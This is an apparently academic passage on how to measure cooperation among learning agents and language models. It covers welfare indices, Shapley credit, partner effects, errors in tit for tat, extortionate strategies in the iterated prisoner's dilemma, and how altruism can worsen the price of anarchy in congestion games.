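With more players, a single number can leave out much of what matters about an outcome. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied groups of learning agents that collect apples in a shared orchard. Apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare stays bare for the rest of the episode. An agent can also tag another agent with a beam, which puts it out of play for 25 steps. The researchers used four measures.

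| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Total reward of all agents per time step |
| Equality | One minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' rewards |
| Sustainability | Average time in the episode at which agents collect rewards |
| Peace | Average number of agents not in time-out |

For N agents with rewards R₁ to R_N, equality is

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).

Grim's match above, with totals of 41 and 11, has an equality of 0.71, where the lowest possible value for two players with non-negative payoffs is 0.5. Mutual defection scores the maximum of 1, so equality means little without a measure of total welfare.

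The four measures moved in different directions as the agents learned. At first the agents harvested slowly and the apples lasted. After about 900 episodes they harvested so well that they destroyed the stock, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. Efficiency and sustainability later recovered, but peace declined. The agents had learned to tag their rivals, which left fewer agents harvesting at any moment and gave the apples time to regrow. Someone who looked only at efficiency would have concluded that the agents had learned to cooperate.

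*Welfare Diplomacy*, by Mukobi and colleagues, combines a measure of welfare with a test of how stable it is. It uses a version of the board game Diplomacy, in which seven countries compete for territory. Each year a player earns one point for every supply centre it controls beyond its number of military units. Everyone can do well by disarming, but a country that disarms is easy to invade. The researchers had seven copies of a language model play one another and computed Nash welfare with all baselines at zero, so the group scores zero if any country has no points. GPT-4 scored highest of the models tested, while many did no better than a policy that moved at random.

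They then measured exploitability by replacing one or two of the copies with an exploiter. The exploiter first plays like the GPT-4 agent. Once the others have few units left, or three years have passed, it switches to a policy trained to conquer territory, and near the end it disarms to collect points. Its exploitability score for a single exploiter is

payoff as exploiter − payoff in the same seat when all seven are copies.

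With two exploiters, the researchers used the gain of the less successful one as the score. Even a single exploiter could profit. The models often kept attributing peaceful motives to a neighbour that was already attacking them. The models date from 2023, and the exact scores are uncertain because the researchers ran only one game for each choice of exploiters. Such a score is also only a lower bound, because a cleverer exploiter might gain more.

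The standard matrix shows why welfare alone is not enough. A pair of always-cooperate players and a pair of tit-for-tat players both reach W = 1. But in a ten-round match, a player that switches to defection gains 20 points against always cooperate and at most 2 against tit for tat, which it gets by defecting only in the last round.

### Whose payoffs to count

Melting Pot, a set of test games for learning agents, places them among unfamiliar co-players. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) define its main score as the average reward of the tested agents alone. In another test, copies of a single policy control every player, to find out what would happen if everyone behaved that way. Some agents did well in a mixed team but badly among copies of themselves, because each had learned only one part of the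 job.

The researchers also trained "prosocial" versions of their agents, which learned to maximise the whole group's average reward instead of their own. These scored lower overall than the selfish versions, partly because they had learned only how to cooperate with cooperators, and defectors exploited them. (In Clean Up, where berries grow only if somebody cleans a river, only prosocial agents did much better than random.) But the unfamiliar co-players earned more on average with the prosocial agents than with the selfish ones. So which kind of agent scores better depends on whether the tester counts the agents' rewards or their partners'.

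*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), the second version of the test, keeps the tested agents' reward as the main score. It rejects the total reward of all players because that total is always zero in purely competitive games, which the test also includes. For practical applications, it suggests also measuring the co-players' average reward, to indicate how the agents might affect people, and how equally the co-players share any benefit or harm. A test of cooperation should probably use these secondary measures as its main ones.

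The same problem affects the results of CoopEval, in which Tewolde and colleagues had six language models play one another in every combination in four social dilemmas. Like the welfare index, their scale sets universal defection at 0 and universal cooperation at 1, but it scores each model's own payoff. Besides the plain one-shot games, they tested several arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players.

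| Arrangement | Average payoff, all models equally common | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated game with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners who see a player's past rounds | 0.32 | not computed |
| New partners who also see earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not computed |
| Mediator that players may let choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
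| Contracts for payments that depend on actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earn more become more common over 1,000 steps. Selection nearly eliminated cooperation in the one-shot games but made it almost universal under the three arrangements for which this result could be computed. A third measure, the deviation rating, ranks the models against one another, much as chess ratings rank players.

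The average score over all the models is a sound measure of the group's outcome, but a single model's score is harder to interpret. In the one-shot games, GPT-4o was the only model that still cooperated often, and it had the lowest score, −0.13, because the others defected against it. With contracts, the version of Gemini 3 Flash that answered without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, scored 0.56. All the models were told to maximise their own points, so these scores fairly measure success at the task, but using them to measure cooperativeness would sometimes rank a less cooperative model above a more cooperative one.

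### Replacing the agent

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the perspective of an individual, who wants to achieve its own goals, from that of a planner, who wants a whole population to do well. The welfare index suits the planner. To use it to judge one agent, a tester has to know how much of the result that agent caused, which requires comparing the result with those of games in which another player took the agent's place.

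Suppose A plays tit for tat and B always cooperates. They earn 60 points in ten rounds, so W is 1. We can replace A, B, or both with a reference policy that always defects. The table gives the sum index and the lowest-payoff index for each case.

| Policy in A's seat | Policy in B's seat | Sum | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Always cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | Always cooperate | 0.75 | −0.5 |
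| Tit for tat | Always defect | 0.075 | −0.05 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 0 | 0 |

The simplest way to credit an agent is to take the actual score and subtract the score with the reference policy in the agent's place. When outcomes are scored by the sum, A's credit is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and B's is 1 − 0.075 = 0.925. These add up to 1.175, although the whole improvement over mutual defection is 1. Replacement counts some of the improvement twice because part of it depends on both agents.

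Replacement credit also depends on the reference. If the reference always cooperated, A would get no credit, since two unconditional cooperators also earn 60 points. The best reference is usually whatever the agent would actually replace, such as the previous version of the same system.

Credit also depends on the other players, because whether an agent helps the group by cooperating can depend on how many others already do. In the orchard game, Perolat and colleagues estimated how rewards change as agents switch from a policy that tags others to one that does not. Late in training, if more than five agents were already refraining from tagging, a further switch helped the remaining taggers and hurt the other non-taggers. The group's average reward was highest with seven non-taggers, although each agent always did better by tagging.

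### Averaging marginal contributions

The Shapley value avoids counting anything twice. Imagine that all the agents start with the reference policy and switch to their own policies one at a time. Each agent's credit is the change in welfare when it switches, averaged over every possible order. If v(S) is the welfare index when only the agents in group S play their own policies, agent i's credit among n agents is

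φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not include i.

In the example, A adds 0.075 to the sum index if it switches first and 0.25 if it switches second, an average of 0.1625. B adds 0.75 if it switches first and 0.925 if it switches second, an average of 0.8375. The two credits add up to 1.

| Credit | Replacement, sum | Shapley, sum | Replacement, lowest payoff | Shapley, lowest payoff |
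|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, tit for tat | 0.25 | 0.1625 | 1.5 | 0.725 |
| B, always cooperate | 0.925 | 0.8375 | 1.05 | 0.275 |

In this match, where both players cooperated in all ten rounds, the division of credit depends more on the choice of welfare function than on the choice of method. If welfare is the sum of the payoffs, most of the credit goes to the unconditional cooperator, because it produces a high total even when a defector takes nearly everything. If welfare is the lowest payoff, most of the credit goes to tit for tat.

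The methods differ more when two agents depend on each other equally. If A and B both play tit for tat, replacing either one reduces W from 1 to 0.075, so each gets a replacement credit of 0.925. Each has a Shapley value of 0.5. The replacement credit is the relevant figure for deciding whether to keep an agent, because it measures what the group would lose. The Shapley value is better for dividing responsibility for a past result.

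According to *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), the Shapley value is the only method with three properties: the shares add up to the total, agents with equal contributions get equal shares, and larger marginal contributions never bring a smaller share. The Banzhaf index, a related method, gives every group of agents the same weight. It matches the Shapley value for two agents, but with more agents its shares do not always add up to the total. Neither method satisfies what the paper calls performance monotonicity, which roughly means that an agent should not be blamed more for switching to a policy that performs better.

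This failure can occur even in our ten-round game. Suppose B plays tit for tat, while A defects in the first round and cooperates in every later round. The pair scores 0.95 by the sum, and A's Shapley value is 0.775. If A switches to tit for tat, the pair's score rises to 1 but A's Shapley value falls to 0.5. A loses credit because half of its Shapley value depends on the total it would produce with a partner that always defects, which it never met. That total is much higher for a policy that keeps cooperating with a defector than for tit for tat.

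The method also requires many games. If each of seven agents can use either its own policy or the reference policy, there are 128 combinations, and each must be played enough times to give a reliable average.

### Separating agents from partners

A round-robin, in which every agent plays every other, does not require a reference policy. Let x_ij be agent i's payoff when it plays agent j. We can divide it into

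x_ij = m + aᵢ + pⱼ + e_ij,

where m is the overall average, aᵢ is how much better or worse than average agent i does for itself, and pⱼ is how much better or worse agents do when j is their partner. The remainder, e_ij, is specific to the pair. For cooperation, the partner effect p is the interesting part.

The table gives each row policy's total payoff over ten rounds. All three policies also play copies of themselves.

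| Policy | With always cooperate | With tit for tat | With always defect | Own average | Partners' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 | 20.0 | 36.7 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 30 | 9 | 23.0 | 24.7 |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 10 | 24.7 | 6.3 |

The overall average is 22.6, so the partner effects are +14.1 for always cooperate, +2.1 for tit for tat and −16.2 for always defect. The policies rank in the opposite order by their own average scores. CoopEval's full round-robin allows the same comparison for language models. Its mean scores measure how well each model itself did, but one could use the same matches to compute how well each model's partners did.

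Partner effects are comparable only if the agents faced the same partners, which they did not in Affonso's tournament. They also depend on the mix of partners. If we removed always defect from the table, always cooperate and tit for tat would have identical partner effects.

An average also hides how an agent treats different partners. Tit for tat's partners earn 30 points if they cooperate and 14 if they always defect. Without its last term, the formula predicts that always defect would earn 26.8 points against tit for tat, nearly twice its actual score. When remainders are this large, it is better to report the agent's effect on each kind of partner separately.

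### Accidental benefit

All these methods give an agent credit for benefits it produces by accident. Biologists have a similar problem. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, point out that an elephant benefits dung beetles by producing dung, but that calling this cooperation would not be useful. They define cooperation as behaviour that benefits another individual and that natural selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. By contrast, *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* uses the word for any behaviour that benefits someone else, even if the benefit is a by-product.

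The definition in *Social semantics* does not require altruism. West and colleagues describe two species of bacteria that each feed on the other's waste. Both benefit, but this isn't cooperation if each would produce the same waste anyway. If one species evolves to produce more waste because this helps the other, which produces more waste in return, the extra production is cooperation. A selfish agent that has learned to help its partners because they reciprocate would also count as cooperating, even though it gives their welfare zero weight.

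For a trained agent, training takes the place of natural selection. One could retrain the agent in a version of the game where its behaviour no longer benefits anyone else, and see whether it still learns that behaviour. An agent that cooperated because its partners reciprocated should not learn to cooperate this time, because they would have no reason to reward it. The agents in the orchard game would presumably still learn to tag their rivals, since tagging leaves more apples for the tagger whether or not it protects the stock. Tagging made the group more efficient, so a tagger could get credit for the improvement under replacement, but by the biological definition it was not cooperating.

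A tester who has only records of play cannot run this experiment. The tester can use the records to establish that others did better with the agent than with a substitute, but not that training favoured the behaviour because it had this effect.

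## Agents on which the three definitions disagree

The table lists six pairings in the standard matrix, with payoffs averaged per round. In every row, either at least two definitions give different results or at least one depends on something the record doesn't determine. The policy column uses the simplest policy-based definition, that an agent is cooperative if it cooperates as long as nobody has defected. In rows with errors, each player occasionally makes the opposite of its intended move, and the policy column is based on the intended moves.

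| Agent and partner | Payoffs (agent, partner) | Welfare index | Policy | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish grim player with its copy | 3, 3 | 1 | Cooperative | w = 0 |
| Tit for tat with always defect, ten rounds | 0.9, 1.4 | 0.075 | Cooperative | Open |
| Always cooperate with always defect | 0, 5 | 0.75 | Cooperative | w ≥ 1/4 if it knows its partner |
| Tit for tat with its copy, rare errors | 2.25, 2.25 | 0.625 | Cooperative | Open |
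| Win-stay, lose-shift with always cooperate, rare errors | 4, 1.5 | 0.875 | Cooperative | Open |
| Extortioner with always cooperate | 3.73, 1.91 | 0.91 | Not cooperative | Open |

"Open" means that agents with quite different welfare weights could have produced the record.

### A selfish agent with a perfect record

Two copies of grim cooperate in every round and earn 3 each, so the index is (3 + 3 − 2)/4 = 1. Suppose both are selfish and cooperate because another round is always likely enough to make defection unprofitable. Grim is then cooperative under the policy-based and outcome-based definitions, but not under the objective-based one. If the policy-based definition also requires an agent to forgive, grim meets only the outcome-based definition.

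The perfect outcome depends on error-free play. Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, calculated how often policies that respond only to the last round cooperate with copies of themselves in very long matches with rare errors. "Always cooperate" and "win-stay, lose-shift" cooperate almost all the time, tit for tat half the time, and grim almost never. One mistake is enough to start mutual defection between two grim players, and the defection ends only if both cooperate by mistake in the same round. If each player errs in 1% of its moves, a pair has an 82% chance of playing ten rounds without a mistake and a 13% chance of playing a hundred.

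Specifying the error rate therefore settles whether the outcome is good. The disagreement with the objective-based definition remains, because two selfish players who make no mistakes achieve the highest possible total. This disagreement may never matter to someone who meets the agent only in long matches. It would matter if matches became short, since a selfish agent would then stop cooperating, while an agent with a high enough welfare weight would keep cooperating.

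### The exploited agent and the one that defends itself

Tit for tat's index of 0.075 over ten rounds with always defect comes entirely from the first round, the only one in which always defect exploited it. The index is 3/(4n) in a match of n rounds, so it shrinks as the match gets longer. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) considers an endless match, in which the first round no longer affects the average and both players average 1.

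An agent that always cooperates is exploited in all ten rounds, so it earns 0 while its partner earns 50, and its index is 0.75. When the partner never cooperates, an agent can raise their combined payoff only by being exploited.

This ranking depends on the payoffs. A round in which one player exploits the other has an index of

(T + S − 2P)/(2R − 2P),

which is positive only if T + S > 2P. *Evolution of Conformity in Social Dilemmas* adds this condition explicitly, to make mutual defection the worst joint outcome, but a game can be a Prisoner's Dilemma without it. If we raise P from 1 to 2.6, always cooperate scores −0.25 and tit for tat −0.025, so tit for tat comes out ahead. Scoring by the lowest payoff also puts tit for tat ahead, even with the original payoffs.

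The result in this case therefore depends on the choice of welfare function. The total is a sensible measure if both players work for the same owner, who can move the proceeds from one to the other. If they have different owners, it's hard to see why the exploited agent's owner should regard getting 0 while the other player gets 50 as three quarters of the way to full cooperation.

The ranking may also reverse if the partner can learn. A partner that always defects earns 14 points against tit for tat but could earn 30 by cooperating throughout, so it has a strong reason to change. Against always cooperate, it already earns 50 and could only lose by changing. The main reason to retaliate is to encourage the partner to cooperate, and a record of ten rounds with a fixed partner leaves out this effect.

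As for the objective, an agent that knowingly cooperates with a defector in every round must have a welfare weight of at least 1/4, if it isn't confused. We can't conclude that tit for tat's weight is lower just because it defects nine times, because an agent with equal concern for both players might retaliate hoping to get its partner to cooperate.

### Tit for tat with errors

Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, have been cooperating and B defects by mistake. In the next round, A copies the defection while B copies A's earlier cooperation. They take turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake is equally likely to replace a defection, which restores mutual cooperation, or a cooperation, which leads to mutual defection. Mutual defection lasts until another mistake restarts the alternation.

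In the long run the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible results. As Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, explain, each player then averages

(R + S + T + P)/4 = (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25,

which gives an index of 0.625, no better than tossing coins. The average doesn't depend on how rare the errors are, but rarer errors take longer to have their full effect. If each move goes wrong with probability e, each player cooperates in round t with probability

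c = [1 + (1 − 2e)ᵗ]/2,

independently of what the other does in that round. The expected index for the round is (3c − c²)/2. Averaging it over a match gives the following values.

| Rounds | 1% errors | 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

A tester who runs ten-round matches with few errors would therefore see almost nothing wrong.

An agent can intend to cooperate until someone defects and still do badly after a slip, so the policy and the outcome aren't really in conflict here. But the case suggests that a policy-based definition should cover what happens after mistakes, including the agent's own. Win-stay, lose-shift does much better when paired with a copy of itself. After a mistaken defection, both players defect once and then return to cooperation. Each averages about 3 − 5e according to Imhof and colleagues' formula, or 2.95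 with 1% errors, which gives an index of 0.975.

Win-stay, lose-shift treats an unconditional cooperator badly. If it defects by mistake, it earns 5, so it keeps defecting until another mistake makes it stop. In the long run it cooperates half the time and exploits its partner the other half, so it averages (3 + 5)/2 = 4 and its partner averages (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. The index is still 0.875. Without errors, both players would have cooperated throughout. The conditional profile shows the fault, since win-stay, lose-shift never cooperates after exploiting its partner, but a tester who used only error-free matches with cooperators would miss it.

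### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found policies that force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. Under some of these policies, called extortionate, the agent's gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of its partner's, and the partner earns most by always cooperating.

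In their main example, the agent cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting its partner, and 0 after mutual defection. To see what this policy enforces, write v with a subscript for the share of rounds that end in each result, with the agent's move first. Over a long match, the agent's average chance of cooperating in the next round must equal its average rate of cooperation, so

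(11/13)·v_CC + (1/2)·v_CD + (7/26)·v_DC = v_CC + v_CD.

Moving everything to one side and multiplying by 26 gives

−4·v_CC − 13·v_CD + 7·v_DC = 0.

Now let x and y be the average payoffs of the agent and its partner, and consider (x − 1) − 3(y − 1). A round of mutual cooperation contributes 2 − 6 = −4 to this quantity. Being exploited contributes −1 − 12 = −13, exploiting the partner contributes 4 + 3 = 7, and mutual defection contributes 0. These are the same coefficients, so

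x − 1 = 3(y − 1).

The agent always gains three times as much over mutual defection as its partner does. The derivation doesn't depend on the partner's policy, so the relation also holds for a partner with a longer memory.

If the partner always cooperates, only CC and DC occur. The agent leaves CC with probability 2/13 and returns to it from DC with probability 7/26, so its cooperation rate c satisfies (2/13)c = (7/26)(1 − c), which gives c = 7/11, or 64%. Its average payoff is 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73, and its partner's is 3 × 7/11 = 1.91. The index is (5.64 − 2)/4 = 0.91.

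That score is less impressive than it looks, because any agent paired with an unconditional cooperator scores at least 0.75. Much harsher extortion also lowers the index only slightly. In the table, the factor is the multiple that the agent enforces, and the partner always cooperates.

| Factor | Agent | Partner | Index by total | Index by lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
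| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| No limit | 4.33 | 1 | 0.83 | 0 |

Policies with a factor of 1, such as tit for tat, enforce equal payoffs. As the factor grows, the partner's gain shrinks toward zero, but the index based on the total payoff never falls below 0.83. The policy-based definition classes an extortioner as uncooperative because it sometimes defects after mutual cooperation. Basing the index on the lowest payoff instead removes most of the conflict with that definition.

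The extortioner's index falls to 0 with some other partners. Tit for tat forces x = y, which is compatible with the extortioner's own relation only if each player averages 1, so the index is 0. The index is also 0 with always defect. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) note in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* that extortioners get only the mutual-defection payoff from each other.

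The extortioner's objective is easy to misjudge. Against a partner that will always cooperate, a purely selfish agent would defect every time and earn 5. The extortioner earns 1.27 points a round less than that, and its partner gets 1.91 more. An agent that knows its partner will cooperate and maximises x + w·y would mix the two actions only if it were indifferent between them, which requires w ≈ 1.27/1.91 ≈ 2/3. Someone who fitted a welfare weight to this record would therefore conclude that the extortioner cares substantially about its partner. But a selfish agent could produce the same record if it had adopted the policy to teach an adaptive partner to cooperate.

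Extortion can be detected from a conditional profile. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, give three conditions, which in the standard matrix are

p_DD = 0, p_CD + p_DC < 1, and p_CC = [1 + 2(p_CD + p_DC)]/3.

Observed frequencies will rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so the measure is how far a profile is from satisfying it. The evidence also depends on the partner, because a match with always cooperate never produces CD or DD. The record of such a match therefore lacks two of the four probabilities, even though extortion succeeds in it.

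### People who resist extortion

Press and Dyson's prediction assumes that the partner adapts to maximise its own payoff. Hilbe and colleagues tested this by having 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous, without telling them what kind of player they faced. All four programs rewarded cooperation. People cooperated 34.2% of the time with extortioners and 67.7% of the time with generous programs. The extortioners earned more than the people they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) disputes that ranking, so it may not hold under all conditions.

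The definitions also disagree about the students who withheld cooperation. Against the stronger extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often earned about €0.011 less a round, and the program earned €0.029 less. The outcome was therefore worse by any welfare function that rises with each player's payoff. If we assume the students were maximizing x + w·y, where x is the student's payoff and y is the program's, withholding cooperation makes sense only if w is below −0.011/0.029, or about −0.38, which makes the students look spiteful.

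That explanation is doubtful, since students randomly assigned to generous programs cooperated readily. Some may not have learned in time that cooperating would increase their payoff. But the programs were equally complex and offered similar incentives, and more than half the participants said that concern for equality had affected their decisions. So many of these people were conditional cooperators under the policy-based definition. The conflict with the objective-based definition comes from describing a preference for fairness with a single welfare weight. The conflict with the outcome-based definition is real if the extortioner never changes, because both sides then lose and get nothing in return.

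### One policy, many outcome scores

Tit for tat has an index of 1 with a copy of itself when neither player errs, 0.625 with a copy of itself over a long match with errors, and 0.075 over ten rounds with always defect. It always responds to a given history in the same way. A single score for its outcomes would have to be an average over some choice of partners, error rates and match lengths.

Tournament results vary for the same reason. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recovered the original code of the 63 entries and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, with an average score of 2.88 a round, but they found that the original field especially favoured it. In the 2024 study of extortion, which used 204 strategies and the same payoffs, tit for tat averaged 2.64 and came 69th. Glynatsi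 and colleagues compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across diverse settings.

The ranking also depends on whether strategies are judged by matches won or by average score. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* points out that tit for tat won Axelrod's tournaments even though it can never outscore its partner in a match. In the field of 204, an extortioner with a factor of 2 won 85% of its matches but came 200th by average score, and 65% of its rounds ended in mutual defection.

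How a policy is classified can also depend on whether errors occur during play. Murase and colleagues class tit for tat as a rival because in an endless game it never averages less than its partner. Without errors, it also cooperates fully with a copy of itself, which a partner strategy must do, but even rare errors prevent this. A tester using these terms has to state the error rate as well as the policy.

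### What can be said for each definition

Judging the policy has the advantage that an agent carries it from one partner to the next. Tit for tat scores low with always defect mostly because of the defector, and a policy-based definition doesn't count that against tit for tat. It also classes the extortioner as uncooperative, even though total payoffs look good when the extortioner has a submissive partner. Such a definition can require more than never defecting first and still be possible to meet. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a policy called CAPRI that is both a partner and a rival. It cooperates, accepts punishment for its own mistakes, punishes its partner's, recovers mutual cooperation, and otherwise defects.

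A policy covers only one game, however, and an agent may adopt a new one when the rules change or it learns something. Knowing the agent's objective would let us predict the new policy. Suppose an agent that has always cooperated discovers that it could extort its partner, which would raise its own payoff from 3 to 3.73 and lower its partner's from 3 to 1.91. If it gives its partner's payoff weight w, it prefers extortion when 0.73 > 1.09w, or when w is below about 2/3. A selfish agent and one with equal concern for both players may have had identical records until then, but only the selfish one would switch. The objective is therefore worth caring about even if it is the hardest of the three to measure.

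Outcomes matter because payoffs affect the people who deal with an agent, whatever its policy or objective. When errors occur, two tit-for-tat players with sound policies, and perhaps kind objectives, can do little better than chance over a thousand rounds. Measuring the outcome reveals this without any theory of how the agents work, provided the test includes errors and runs long enough for them to affect the payoffs.

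## Games in which kinder objectives give worse outcomes

Good intentions can lead to a poor outcome even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose A and B reach a narrow doorway at the same moment, and each must go or yield without knowing what the other will do. If only one goes, that player gets 3 and the other gets 2. If both yield, they waste time and get 1 each, and if both go, they collide and get 0 each.

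If both players are fully altruistic, with a welfare weight of 1, each values a result by the players' total payoff. That total is 5 if exactly one goes, 2 if both yield and 0 if both go. They agree that the two results in which exactly one goes are best, but their objectives don't favour one of these results over the other.

An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. "A goes and B yields" is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. But if nothing distinguishes the players' roles and they have no convention, they can't coordinate on either. The remaining equilibrium is symmetric, with each player going with the same probability p. Going and yielding must then be equally good:

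5(1 − p) = 5p + 2(1 − p), so p = 3/8.

The expected total is 5 × 5/8 = 3.125, out of a possible 5.

The lack of a convention holds the altruistic players back, not their altruism. Without a convention, two selfish players would each go half the time and average a total of 3, and no shared probability of going gives a higher average total than 3/8. But two selfish players who follow a convention, such as letting the person on the right go first, get the full 5, and neither would gain by breaking it. A tester who judged by outcomes would rank the selfish pair with a convention above the altruistic pair without one.

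Even players with identical payoffs can settle on the worse of two equilibria. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, describe a game that gives each player a payoff of 2 if both choose one action, 1 if both choose the other, and nothing if they differ. Two competent learners may end up with 1 each, because neither can do better by switching alone. Loftin and colleagues also argue that a newcomer can't reliably cooperate with a population that uses arbitrary conventions unless it has learned those conventions, for example by watching members play one another.

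### How bad an equilibrium can be

In games where players try to keep costs down, the price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, so 1 is ideal. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. For a class of games, researchers look for the highest value that any game in the class can reach.

One might expect altruism to lower the price of anarchy, but it can raise it. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, studied this in congestion games, where players choose resources such as roads, and each resource gets slower as more players use it. A player's perceived cost is

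(1 − α) × own cost + α × total cost,

where α is the welfare weight w, as in Baumann's definition, applied equally to all the other players.

One example has three drivers, three main roads and three side roads. Each driver's delay is twice the number of users on a main road and equal to the number of users on a side road. Each driver has a short route made up of one main road and one side road, neither of which is on anyone else's short route. Each driver also has a long route, which uses the other two drivers' main roads and one of their side roads.

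| Situation | One driver's delay | Other two drivers' delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All take short routes | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| All take long routes | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| One driver switches from long to short | 8 | 19 | 27 |

If all three drivers are on a long route, a selfish driver switches to the short route because its own delay falls from 9 to 8. The short route is better for a selfish driver whatever the others do, so three selfish drivers all take it and reach the lowest total delay, 9. A fully altruistic driver also counts the extra delay that its switch causes the others. Switching would leave the total at 27, so it has no reason to move, and three altruists can remain at three times the lowest total delay.

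This equilibrium is fragile because the altruists are indifferent, and once one switches, another would prefer to switch too. But if the delay on main roads is 1.9 per user instead of 2, each altruist strictly prefers to stay, and the total is still 2.97 times the minimum.

In a simpler example, two players with α = 0.5 split the cost of a service priced at 4, although they could split another priced at 1. A player who switches alone pays 1 instead of 2, but leaves the other paying 4 instead of 2. The player saves 1 and counts the other's loss of 2 at half weight, so switching brings no net gain. Two fully altruistic players would never switch one at a time, however expensive the old service was, because the first switch always adds 1 to the total cost.

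The table gives the price of anarchy for four classes of games, assuming all players are equally altruistic. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues derived the first and third formulas in 2010. The last formula comes from a longer version of the work by Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*.

| Class of games | Bound | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
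| Congestion, linear delays | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Cost sharing, two players | 2/(1 − α) | 2 | 4 | No limit |
| Congestion, linear delays, same choice of one resource for everyone | 4/(3 + α) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Congestion, linear delays, countless tiny players | 4/(3 + 2α − α²) | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |

Altruism makes the worst case worse in the first two classes and better in the last two. Chen and colleagues explain the worsening by noting that one player's change of strategy can affect many others. Altruists take those effects into account, so more situations are stable, including some bad ones.

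Altruistic players also accept more good outcomes. In the first class, the upper bound on the price of stability is 2/(1 + α), which falls from 2 to 1 as altruism increases. If everyone is fully altruistic, all players want to minimise the same total, so the best possible outcome is always an equilibrium, but the players may not reach it.

These results describe the worst equilibrium of the worst game in each class, and don't indicate how often players would end up in it. The formulas for the first two classes hold when players have settled on fixed choices. They also limit the average cost while players keep learning, provided that in the long run no player would have done better by sticking to a single choice. The third formula applies only when players don't randomise. If they do, the price of anarchy for that class can get arbitrarily close to 2, or exceed it, at any level of altruism.

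Players may also fail to reach a stable situation. Hoefer and Skopalik, in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, found that when some players are altruistic, there is often no equilibrium in which players don't randomise, although there is one if delays are linear. Chen and colleagues knew of no systematic study of whether altruism helps or hurts in real traffic or infrastructure.

### When malice helps

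The last row of the table covers road networks with so much traffic that no single driver affects anyone's delay. Suppose there are two routes across town, each with a narrow road and a wide one. The delay on a narrow road equals the share of all drivers who use it, and the delay on a wide road is always 1. Drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 1.5. Adding an instant shortcut lets drivers use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. Every selfish driver takes it, so both narrow roads carry all the traffic and each trip takes 2.

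Altruism helps drivers here, since with α = 0.5 only a third of them take the shortcut and the average trip takes about 1.56. But a saboteur who blocks the shortcut helps them even more, because they go back to their old routes and the trip takes 1.5 again. A saboteur who considered only where the drivers were at the time would have thought that blocking the road they all used was an effective way to harm them.

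Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *Congestion games with malicious players*, showed that a similar reversal can happen when malicious players use the roads themselves. Rational players minimise their own delay, while malicious players try to maximise the rational players' average delay. If a short-sighted malicious player gains control of part of the traffic, the new equilibrium may be better for the remaining rational players, an effect that Babaioff and colleagues call the "windfall of malice". The effect can occur in some networks, but the result gives no reason to expect it in a typical one.

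*Fear in Mediation* examines whether a mediator, who recommends an action to each player, could produce such improvements without malice. It proves that no mediator can improve on the best equilibrium in the games that Babaioff and colleagues studied.

### Threats that altruists won't carry out

Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish someone who betrays them.

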